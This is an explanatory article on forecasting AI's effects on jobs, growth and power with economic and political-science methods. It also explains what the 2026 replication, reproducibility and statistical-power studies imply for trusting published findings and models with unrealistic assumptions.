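# Economics and political science as models for forecasting AI's effects, and what their replication problems imply

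## What does it mean to forecast AI's effects with economics or political science?

Forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence means estimating how its use will change how much the economy produces, who has work and at what pay, how likely states are to fight, and who holds power. Forecasting AI itself is a separate task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) published by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the date when a system can do something from the dates when organisations put it to use and when society changes as a result. Economists and political scientists mostly study the change in society, and have to take the two earlier dates from others or guess them.

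Some of the outcomes have standard measures. Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. They measure pay by wages and by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Employment is harder to measure because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for a job. In the survey behind Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expects unemployment of 5 to 6 percent in 2030 whether AI advances slowly or rapidly, but under rapid progress, more of the people without work would be early retirees or workers who had stopped searching. Political scientists commonly count a conflict as a war once it kills 1,000 people in battle in a year. Concentration of power has no agreed unit, though *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*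 (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists it among nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, along with growth, income distribution and geoeconomics. Transformative AI here means AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

### Four tools and one example

Clerks, secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service staff, for example, spend their days on text and records. Researchers have four ways of estimating what AI will do to these office jobs.

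A formal model is a set of equations describing how people and firms behave, which a researcher uses to work out what happens when something changes. Researchers studying AI usually use a task-based model, in which the economy makes its output from many tasks and either people or machines do each one, whichever is cheaper. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built one in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. The user supplies the inputs, chiefly the share of tasks that AI can affect by 2030, the fraction of those on which people actually use it, the productivity gain, and how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping. If AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and people use it on 20 percent of those, it touches 4 percent of all work; if those shares are 50 and 60 percent, it touches 30 percent. In the model, employment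 in "cognitive" occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff together) falls between mid-2026 and 2030 by 0.5 percent under the mildest of three sets of inputs, 3.9 percent under the middle one and 21.5 percent under the most extreme. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Each is a conditional forecast, which states what follows if a named assumption holds without claiming that it will.

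A causal estimate measures what AI has already done. Nobody can observe the same workplace over the same months both with and without AI, so researchers need a comparison group. In an experiment, they create one by randomly choosing which workers get an AI tool. In a natural experiment, they look for an accident of law, timing or geography that divided people in much the same way. Such accidents are hard to find for employment across a whole country, so economists often compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment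 of experienced workers held steady. That difference measures AI's effect only if nothing else affected the exposed occupations in particular over the same period, so the paper describes its evidence as "consistent with" an effect of AI.

A departure from a past trend is weaker evidence. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 growth path implies. The calculation uses the past trend as its comparison group, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes of the gap.

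Statistical forecasting extends patterns in past data, with or without a theory of why they arose. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses it every year to project employment in hundreds of occupations. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0 percent and the largest loss of any major occupational group. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* forecasts a 6.0 percent fall for general office clerks. Both figures assume that technology keeps improving at its historical pace. The BLS warns that if progress speeds up sharply, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

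Another method is expert judgement, which means asking people likely to know, preferably those whose earlier answers have been checked. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. When asked to rank occupations by expected change in employment to 2030, the economists put clerical workers near the bottom, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Expert surveys can also yield little information. A May 2026 poll of US economists found them "rather unsure" about AI and jobs, in the words of Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*.

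Comparing these numbers directly is mostly a mistake. The government's 4.0 percent is close to the middle scenario's 3.9 percent only by coincidence. The government's figure covers office support staff over ten years with no acceleration in technology, while the scenario's covers every cognitive occupation over three and a half years, with AI affecting 12 percent of all work by the end. The payroll figure covers only young workers and compares them with other workers instead of with an earlier year.

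Political scientists apply the same methods to other outcomes. They write game-theoretic models of why two states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. They treat very close elections as natural experiments, because a few votes decide the winner almost at random. They also fit statistical models that estimate each country's probability of civil war, and they consult country specialists. (The word "superforecaster" comes from research on geopolitical questions, as Karger and colleagues note.) But they have far fewer cases to study than an economist with millions of payroll records. Great powers, for example, have fought each other only a handful of times in the past century.

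### What the statistical terms mean

The 16 percent in the payroll study is an effect size, which is the size of a measured relationship and has to be read with its units. It is a fall relative to a comparison group, so it does not mean that 16 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. The figure would have been the same if employment in the exposed occupations had stayed flat while the comparison group grew by 19 percent. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses percentage points instead. It reports that initial employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates fell by 5 points, meaning five fewer in work out of every hundred.

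A result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time, by convention, when the true effect is zero. Because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, a trivial effect can pass this test in a large sample, and a large effect can fail it in a small one. Passing at the 5 percent level doesn't make a finding 95 percent likely to be true, because that likelihood also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and on statistical power.

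Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose AI has cut the number of office clerks by 2 percent, and a researcher has a fairly small survey whose estimates have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5 percentage points. To count as significant, an estimate must reach about 1.96 × 1.5, or 2.9 percent. The study has a power of roughly 27 percent, while researchers usually aim for 80. When it does find a significant effect, it almost always reports a fall of at least 2.9 percent, nearly 50 percent larger than the real one. If journals then prefer significant or striking results, which is called publication bias, readers see mostly the exaggerated estimates. This is one reason many published findings shrink or vanish when someone checks them.

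Disciplines disagree about what to call the different ways of checking a result. Reproducibility is most usefully defined as getting the published result again from the same data and the same analysis. Checking for it catches coding errors and missing files. ADP's payroll records are private, so an outsider would need the company's permission to try. Robustness means getting the same conclusion from the same data under other reasonable analyses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms, and also occupations that people can do remotely, and the decline remained. Another analytical choice is which jobs to call "exposed". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes a comparison of five exposure measures by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok found that the measures disagree most about the jobs widely expected to be at risk, such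 as telemarketers and tax preparers.

Replicability means getting the same result from new data. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard looked for the early-career decline in Danish data and found a similar one, but according to Karger and colleagues' summary, it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. This replicated the pattern but weakened the case that AI adoption explains it. Because the study used data from another country, it also tested external validity, which is whether a result that is true where it was found also holds in another place, time or population.

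### Is it true, does it carry over, does it predict?

Using a social science finding to forecast AI's effects raises three questions: whether the finding is true, whether it still holds in a changed world, and whether it predicts outcomes. The answers can differ for the same finding.

A finding can be true in one setting and not apply in another. The 2024 blog post *Sci-fi economics* discusses a well-known study of call-centre workers who were given an early language model, which raised the productivity of less skilled workers more than that of skilled ones. The post accepts this result but argues that it is little help in predicting AI's wider effects, because language models had improved enormously since the study and companies looked likely to automate whole customer conversations instead of assisting workers with them. A related worry in macroeconomics is the Lucas critique, the argument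 that relationships estimated under one policy or regime may not hold under another.

A model can also apply to AI and still fail to predict its effects. The equations of Korinek and colleagues might describe the economy of 2030 perfectly, but nobody could use them to predict the number of office jobs without knowing which inputs to use. Forecasts that are conditional on particular inputs are still useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts also help show why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and found that experts differ about the long run mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree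 about how fast AI will improve. If that is right, knowing exactly how AI will progress would not settle most of the disagreement.

Prediction can succeed without understanding causes, and the only real test is to compare old forecasts with what happened. Heppner (2025) did this for the US government's occupational projections. They often had the direction right but understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists was projected to grow by 23 percent but grew by 553 percent. The projections also showed the long decline in secretaries and administrative staff levelling off, contrary to the historical pattern. If the current projection of a 4 percent fall in office support jobs is also too low by a factor of two to three, the actual fall would be about 8 to 12 percent, but that factor describes the whole job market and may not hold for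 any one group.

### Why economists are arguing about this now

The complaint that economics studies the past and neglects the future is older than the current alarm. *Sci-fi economics* argues that economists' careers depend on publishing, and that what they can publish is retrospective analysis of experiments or policy changes. Applying such work to the future requires an unstated assumption that the future will be like the past, which the post calls "temporal validity". The post calls for rigorous models of economies that do not exist yet. It rejects the conclusions of a model of AI and productivity by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, but praises the model because its explicit assumptions and definite number allow other people to dispute it and later check it.

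The complaint is partly out of date in 2026, since both the Anthropic scenarios and the expert survey look forward. Looking backward is also defensible, because the available data are about the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered including faster, AI-driven productivity growth in its projections but decided against it, because it had no data on how the gains would differ between industries and judged any adjustment "highly speculative".

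On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that the resulting economic transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster. It ends by urging economists, policymakers and leaders of the technology industry to start work at once, both on understanding how such AI would change the economy and on steering it so that it complements people. The statement doesn't go as far as saying that economics is behind, but its organisers were blunter in the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). There, Erik Brynjolfsson says that AI capabilities are "advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications", and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at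 the AI evaluation group METR, speaks of driving in fog.

Within days the list was approaching 2,000 names. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes this broad agreement to keeping the text "tight and vague". John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should build guardrails "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. The organisers want to hurry because the economics of transformative AI is poorly understood, and Cochrane would leave the technology alone for the same reason.

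## How often do published findings survive checking, and why do many fail?

On 1 April 2026 the journal *Nature* published four large studies of how well social science findings hold up when other researchers check them. Three came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and covered papers from 2009 to 2018 in economics, political science, psychology, business, education and sociology. The economist Abel Brodeur's Institute for Replication ran the fourth, which covered economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023.

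The main success rates range from 34 to 85 percent. They differ mostly because the teams asked different questions about different sets of papers, so anyone using these rates to judge a finding has to know what each one measures.

### Getting the published numbers again

Reproducibility, the least demanding check, means running the same analysis on the same data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, took a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals and looked for the data, first online and then by writing to the authors. They obtained it for 146 papers, or 24.3 percent. The share was 54.1 percent in political science, 39.2 percent in economics and 14.5 percent in the other fields combined. Eleven more economics papers used restricted data that the authors could not share.

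The team tested 145 papers, including some whose datasets it had to rebuild from the original sources. It got exactly the published numbers for 52.6 percent of them. For 72.1 percent it got at least approximately the published numbers, meaning effects within 15 percent of the original and p-values within 0.05. (These figures come from the accepted manuscript. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, gives 53.6 percent for exact matches.)

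Success depended on what the original authors had shared. With both data and code, Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced 75 percent of papers. The rate fell to 43.2 percent when they had only the data and had to write new code from the paper's description, and to 11 percent when they also had to rebuild the dataset. Many failures may therefore mean only that a paper described its methods too vaguely to repeat. If every paper without available data counts as a failure, just 17.5 percent were at least approximately reproducible. That figure is the better measure of whether an outsider can verify a typical result, while 72.1 percent is probably closer to how often authors report their results accurately.

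Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 79 economics papers and 31 political science papers from 12 leading journals that all require authors to share data and code. They reproduced 85 percent. Saunders calls this "a huge jump" from the SCORE figure and takes it as a sign that the sharing rules are working. Most of the jump seems to come from more authors sharing their files, and little from their making fewer mistakes. The rules probably did help, since the share of papers in these journals with data and code files rose from 59 percent in 2014 to close to 90 percent by 2021–23. But among SCORE's older papers with both data and code, the rate was already 75 percent for exact matches and 88.1 percent for approximate ones.

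Code that runs can still be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about 25 percent of the studies. In the worst cases, the authors had duplicated many observations, mislabelled who received the treatment, or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not all of the errors changed a conclusion. The true share is probably above 25 percent, because many authors shared only cleaned data, which hides any mistakes they made while cleaning it.

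### Giving the same data to other analysts

Two competent researchers analysing the same dataset may define "employed" differently, drop different outliers or adjust for different background factors. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how much such choices matter. They picked one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim and its data to at least five researchers, who each analysed the data as they thought best, producing 504 reanalyses in total.

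To compare results, the team converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary). Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57 percent came within 0.20. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes did. The researcher reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24 percent, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2 percent.

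Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion in 34 percent of the studies. If each reanalyst had independently had a 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed only about 22 percent of the time. The disagreements must therefore be concentrated in some of the studies, while others are quite solid. Nearly half of the experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers analyse events they did not control. This is worrying for research on whole economies and on wars, where experiments are rarely possible.

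Researchers who rated their own statistical skills highly departed from the original results about as often as the others, which suggests that incompetent reanalysis does not explain the differences. Studies with larger samples were no more robust. The design may have made the original papers look more robust than they were, because the reanalysts could read them and may have been drawn towards the published method, and because Aczel and colleagues had already removed studies that failed a reproducibility check. But some reanalysts may have wanted to find something new, which would have had the opposite effect.

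Brodeur and colleagues found similar results when they tested the robustness of recent papers. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72 percent stayed significant and kept their direction under other reasonable analyses. That share was lowest, at 45 percent, when the outcome was measured differently. The median effect was 99 percent of its published size.

These papers were not a random sample. Many of the checks began at one-day events called replication games, where small teams chose a paper from a shortlist, and Brodeur and colleagues say their reproducibility rate may be an optimistic upper bound. They also found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, so the 72 percent might have been lower if every team had been as experienced as those. Aczel and colleagues saw no such pattern, but they asked people to rate their own expertise, which is a weak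 measure.

### Collecting new data

Replication is harder, because it requires new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median replication had 99.6 percent power to detect an effect as large as the published one. The team counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

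Of the 274 claims, 151 replicated, or 55.1 percent. Because some papers supplied many claims, the team also weighted the results so that each paper counted once. A paper with three of its four claims replicated, for example, adds 0.75 to the total. By this count, 80.8 of 164 papers replicated, or 49.3 percent. Replications found no significant effect for 40.4 percent of papers and a significant effect with the opposite pattern for 9.7 percent.

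Effects were also smaller in the replications. Among results the team could express as correlations, the median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that another accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to about 1 percent.

Effects shrank much less when replicators used existing records than when they collected new data. With new data, the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11. With existing records that the original studies had not used, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, though the success rate was about the same. Much of the evidence on jobs and growth comes from existing records, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every estimate in that evidence is more than double the true effect.

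| | Economics | Political science |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with data available (Miske and colleagues) | 39.2% | 54.1% |
| Exactly reproduced, among papers tested (Miske and colleagues) | 67.2% | 65.1% |
| Significant estimates that survived reanalysis (Brodeur and colleagues) | 71% | 78% |
| Studies with coding errors (Brodeur and colleagues) | 26% | 16% |
| Papers replicated (Tyner and colleagues) | 10.2 of 24 (42.5%) | 7.8 of 15 (52.0%) |
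| Median correlation, original and replication (Tyner and colleagues) | 0.28 and 0.13 | 0.16 and 0.05 |

The data are too limited to rank the six fields by replication rate. Economics had the lowest rate, even though it was among the best at reproducibility. Saunders says of economics and political science, "We're better at showing our work. We're not better at being right." But with 24 papers, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for economics runs from 23 to 62 percent, and with 15 papers, the interval for political science runs from 27 to 77 percent. Tyner and colleagues tested whether the six fields differed and found that chance alone would easily produce gaps of this size. There is no good evidence here that economics replicates better or worse than psychology.

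An older comparison favoured economics over psychology. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration replicated 36 percent of the psychology findings it tested, and in 2016 Camerer and colleagues replicated 61 percent of the laboratory economics experiments they tested. Replication Index's *Credibility in Economics* still cites the 61 percent as encouraging. But that figure applies only to laboratory experiments, and few of the findings used to forecast growth or employment come from a laboratory. The 2026 study covers more kinds of economics, but too few papers to establish the field's replication rate.

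### What counts as a success

Tyner and colleagues also scored their replications in 13 different ways, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. An example based on the project's medians helps explain why. Suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10.

- The replication's estimate is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so it is statistically significant, and on the usual measure the finding has replicated.
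- The replication's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The original 0.25 lies outside it, so on this measure the finding has failed.
- Pooling both studies gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is clearly different from zero, so the finding has replicated again.

The confidence-interval measure gave the 28.6 percent and pooling gave the 74.8 percent. The blog post *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026) argues that only one of the 13 is coherent, but Tyner and colleagues had already argued that no measure suits every purpose. Pooling is the easiest to reject here because it counts the original result as part of the evidence for itself. That is safe only if journals publish results regardless of how they come out, and they don't. Of the other two measures, significance is suitable for someone who wants to know whether an effect exists, but someone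 who will put the size of the effect into a model of the economy needs that size to be right, so 28.6 percent is the better guide for them.

The difference between old and new data explains much of the remaining spread. Suppose a survey happens to include unusually many office clerks who have lost their jobs. Any analysis of that survey, however careful, will exaggerate the loss because the error is in the data. That is probably why the median effect kept 99 percent of its size in the reanalyses by Brodeur and colleagues but lost more than half when Tyner and colleagues used new data.

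One apparent exception comes from the 370 reanalyses in which Brodeur and colleagues used new data. Nearly all were in economics, and 87 percent of the significant estimates held. But the new data were often something like a later wave of the same survey, so the question, the population and most of the method stayed the same. The 87 percent is also a share of estimates, not papers, and a single paper can contribute many. The result is therefore more reassuring about extending a study by a few years than about applying its finding in a different setting.

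### What a failed replication means

Tyner and colleagues caution that one failed replication does not refute a claim. The replicators may have been unlucky or made a mistake, or the finding may depend on conditions that nobody noticed. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a replication. If a 2009 study of American political behaviour showed people material about Barack Obama, a replication today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the country where it takes place. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered, and the original theory may not specify one.

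A successful replication doesn't prove a claim either, because it can share a flaw with the original study, such as a bad measure or a hidden common cause, and produce the same misleading result. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem to solve is "overconfidence", since readers treat published claims as more certain than they are.

This defence works better for a single finding than for the whole set. Given the replications' statistical power, roughly nine in ten should have succeeded if the published effect sizes were right, but only about five in ten did. Changed conditions could explain some of the shortfall. If they explain most of it, that is hardly better for a forecaster, who also needs findings to hold when conditions change. But a good part of the shortfall has a more ordinary explanation that requires neither changed conditions nor misconduct.

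### How low power exaggerates real effects

A study with low power reaches significance mostly by overestimating the effect. Suppose the true effect is 1 unit and a study's standard error is also 1 unit. The study's power is then about 17 percent, and significant estimates in the right direction average about 2.5 times the true effect, even if every researcher works honestly.

The exaggeration depends on power:

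| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Average significant estimate, relative to the truth | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 times | almost none |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 17% | 1 | 2.5 times | about 1 in 110 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 times | about 1 in 22 |

Now suppose another team tries to replicate the published 2.5. Assuming that figure is correct, the team collects enough data to have 99.6 percent power to detect it, the median in the SCORE replications. That requires a standard error of about 0.54. But the real effect is still 1, which is less than two of the new standard errors, so the replication has only about a 45 percent chance of detecting it. On average its estimate will be 1, which is 60 percent below the published figure, the same proportional drop as from 0.25 to 0.10.

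The match with the SCORE results is partly luck. A literature in which half the effects are accurate and half are zero could also replicate about half the time. Still, based on the calculation, we would expect a replication rate near 50 percent from a field full of real effects, small studies and journals that prefer significant results.

### How low is power in economics and political science?

Calculating a study's power requires knowing the true effect, which is what the study was trying to estimate. Using the study's own estimate would be circular, since any estimate that is just significant would automatically imply 50 percent power. *The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) instead used meta-analyses, which pool all the available estimates of the same effect. It treated the pooled average as the true effect and calculated how likely each study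 was to detect it. A study counted as adequately powered if the true effect was at least 2.8 of its standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus the 0.84 needed to reach significance 80 percent of the time.

Ioannidis and colleagues applied this to 159 meta-analyses containing 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies. The median power was 18 percent or less, about the same as in the example above. In half of the research areas, nearly 90 percent of the results were underpowered. They compared the reported results with an average of only the adequately powered ones and judged that nearly 80 percent of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and a third of them by a factor of four or more.

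Political science looks worse. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to 16,649 hypothesis tests from 46 articles that reported meta-analyses. The median power was about 10 percent, and only one test in ten reached 80 percent power. Among significant estimates with the same sign as the pooled average, the median was three times as large as that average. Fifteen percent of the significant estimates had the opposite sign.

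These figures may overstate the studies' power. Arel-Bundock and colleagues treated averages of published estimates as the true effects, so if the published estimates are inflated, actual power is lower than they calculated. They also considered the possibility that researchers care only about effects much larger than these averages. When they multiplied every average by five, a third of the tests still had less than 50 percent power. But power varied widely between research areas. Median power was below 10 percent in most areas and above 80 percent in a substantial share, so the discipline's median is a poor guide to any particular topic.

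The share of wrong signs is larger than the 1 in 22 expected at 10 percent power. Half of the tests have even less power than that, which accounts for some of the difference. The true effect may also vary from place to place. Some of the "wrong" signs would then be right for the countries where the researchers found them, but a pooled average treats such differences as error.

Replication Index, a blog on research credibility, uses this point to argue that median power is the wrong number to look at. It reanalyses a larger economics database that Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues published in 2024, in which the median power in leading journals was only 7 percent. If 70 of 100 studies have 10 percent power and the other 30 have 70 percent, the median is 10 percent. But the weak studies will produce about 7 significant results and the strong ones about 21, so three quarters of the significant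 findings come from strong studies. In exact repeats of those 28 studies, about 55 percent would be significant again. Replication Index fits a statistical model that allows for such a mixture, and estimates that the mean power in the database is about 27 percent and that 69 percent of the significant results would replicate.

It also limits how many significant results could be flukes. If 27 percent of all tests come out significant and every real effect is detected, then about 77 percent of the tested hypotheses must be false. Five percent of those, or 3.8 percent of all tests, will be significant by chance. That is 14 percent of the significant results, and the share is lower if tests miss some real effects.

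The objection is right that low median power does not mean most economics findings are false. The 69 percent is harder to accept. Tyner and colleagues found a replication rate of 42.5 percent in economics, and most replications in their project had very high power, although the economics sample was only 24 papers and the new settings may have changed some of the effects. More importantly for forecasting, the calculation counts a finding as false only if the true effect is exactly zero. A real effect that is a third of its published size counts as true, but a forecast that relied on the published size would still be badly wrong.

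### The filter before publication

Low-powered studies mislead readers when publication bias keeps underestimates out of journals. If journals published every estimate, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out in an average.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) measured how often published political science articles report null results, meaning no statistically significant effects. They used language models to read 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010, and checked the models' coding against human experts' coding. Of the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent had abstracts that reported only null results, while more than 90 percent highlighted at least one significant result. The pattern was much the same in every subfield, journal and period. Null results were somewhat more common in experiments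 and in studies whose authors had registered their plans beforehand.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how strongly publication must favor significant results. If each article tests one hypothesis, a quarter of all tests are significant, and 98 percent of the published ones are significant, then a significant result is about 150 times as likely to be published as a null one. Even if 80 percent of all tests were significant, which is far more than is plausible given the power estimates, the ratio would be about 12. Briggs and colleagues used a more careful model and found a similar range, from about 10 to 100.

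The measure has a weakness because most articles test several hypotheses. An article with five tests will seldom find nothing at all, so abstracts reporting only null results would be fairly rare even without a filter. But if the typical test had 10 percent power, five independent tests would all come out null about 59 percent of the time, so such abstracts would not be as rare as 2 percent.

Authors seem to do much of the filtering that causes publication bias, though editors get most of the blame. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, cited by Briggs and colleagues, followed a programme of survey experiments and found that null results mostly stayed unpublished because the researchers never wrote them up. Another team used confidential records of journal submissions and found that suspiciously many results were already just barely significant when the manuscripts arrived, and that peer review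 changed little. Authors may be guessing what editors want. Some psychology journals now accept papers before the results are known. In those papers, 44 percent of the results were positive, compared with 96 percent in ordinary ones.

The filter also bears on the common complaint that replication projects attempt only positive findings and so guarantee some disappointing results. Tyner and colleagues accept that this lowers their success rate a little. But when they recorded every claim in a subsample of 200 papers, 89.6 percent were significant, so choosing positive findings excluded only about a tenth of the published claims, and the heavier selection had taken place before publication.

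### Flexible analysis and incentives

A researcher who gets a null result can try other analyses and keep the most favorable one. This is the same freedom that led the reanalysts in Aczel and colleagues' study to different answers. If there is no real effect, five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one significant result, and twenty have a 64 percent chance. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true chances are lower, but still well above the 5 percent for a single test.

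This can happen without any intent to deceive. A researcher looks at the data, sees that the effect is clearer among men or after 2010, thinks of a good reason why it should be, and runs only that test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths", because different data would have led the same researcher to a different test.

Researchers can't see the analyses that others abandoned, but they can look for signs of selective reporting in published results. In the papers they checked, Brodeur and colleagues found far more t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) just above the significance threshold of 1.96 than just below it. The threshold is arbitrary, so the effects being studied would not by themselves produce such a jump. When other teams with no stake in the outcome reanalysed the same data, the jump disappeared, and the share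 of significant tests fell from 53 to 43 percent. Arel-Bundock and colleagues found similar spikes at the usual thresholds in political science.

The average article lost significance in 29 percent of the tests that the teams repeated, but only three articles lost every significant result. Flexible analysis seems to make real but untidy findings look cleaner and stronger more often than it creates findings from nothing.

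Universities reward researchers for publications, and journals favor new, clear findings. Saunders notes that tenure committees do not count the datasets researchers share. A large study that finds nothing takes years and may never be published, while three small ones give three chances of a significant result. Researchers can respond sensibly to these pressures and still add to the exaggerated findings in the literature.

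Even specialists overestimate how many political science tests have adequate statistical power. Arel-Bundock and colleagues asked 131 people who had published in the discipline's main methodology journal what share of the tests in leading journals had at least 80 percent power. The average guess was 43 percent, while the estimate from the meta-analyses was about 11 percent. If methodologists are this far off, an outsider who uses a significant coefficient from a political science article in a forecast is unlikely to discount it enough.

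## Can a model with false assumptions be scientific?

Replication tests empirical findings, not theory. If a new experiment fails to find that an AI tool makes clerks more productive, it casts doubt on the original finding but does not reveal a mistake in an economic model of clerks and machines. The model's conclusions follow logically from its assumptions, whatever the new data show. Replication matters to models mainly because it tests the numbers people put into them.

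Data can also show that a model's assumptions are false, and they are nearly always false as descriptions of the world. In a typical economic model, firms know exactly how to maximize profit, all workers are alike, and the whole economy may produce a single good.

### Judging a model only by its predictions

Economics textbooks assumed that firms make decisions by comparing the cost of making one more unit with the income from selling it. In the 1940s, Richard Lester and other economists used surveys of businessmen to argue that firms do not decide this way. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that such surveys were irrelevant. He argued that a useful theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out almost everything, and its assumptions will be false as descriptions. They need only be close enough for the theory's purpose, and the only way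 to find out whether they are is to see whether the theory predicts accurately.

In one of Friedman's examples, we predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as possible, as if it knew the laws of optics and could move around. Leaves don't do this, but the prediction is mostly right. Firms might likewise end up charging the most profitable price without calculating it.

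Another example is the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which puts the distance in feet at 16 times the square of the time in seconds. It works for a ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather or for a ball dropped from an aircraft at 30,000 feet. The formula gives 25 seconds for the fall to 20,000 feet, but a baseball would take about twice as long because of air resistance. Friedman concluded that a theory is incomplete without a statement of where it works, and that only experience can supply one. People who quote the essay to defend a model often forget this condition.

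Friedman's defence depends on testable predictions. Herbert Simon's *Testability and Approximation* (1963) divided the theory of the firm into two premises and a conclusion. The premises are that businessmen want to maximise profit and that they can and do work out how. The conclusion is that market prices and quantities are the ones that maximise profit. On Friedman's view, the premises can be false as long as the conclusion is true. But nobody had observed whether the conclusion was true, and Simon could not imagine how anyone would, since an outside tester would be no better than the firms at finding the most profitable price. Economists also use the premises to derive other claims that they cannot test directly, such as who ends up bearing a tax. In such cases, the realism of the premises is a large part of the evidence, and Simon thought the evidence against the second premise was overwhelming.

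A forecast for 2035 also can't be tested until 2035, although the record of similar past forecasts is a partial substitute. In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman compares Friedman's rule to buying a used car after only a test drive. The test drive would be enough if it covered every road the buyer would ever use, but it can't, so the buyer should also check the engine.

Simon suggested replacing Friedman's rule with a "principle of continuity of approximation", which says that if real conditions are close enough to a model's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately right. Galileo could reason about a vacuum because air has little effect on a heavy ball near the ground. This is a better defence of unrealistic models than Friedman's, but it works only when a small change in the assumptions makes a small change in the result. A modeller can check this by varying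 the assumptions. Simon also warned against judging a simplified theory's fit by statistical significance rather than by whether its deviation from reality is small enough to tolerate.

### Models as imagined worlds

Some of the most admired models in economics make no precise predictions. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) asks what people learn from such models, using George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market as one example.

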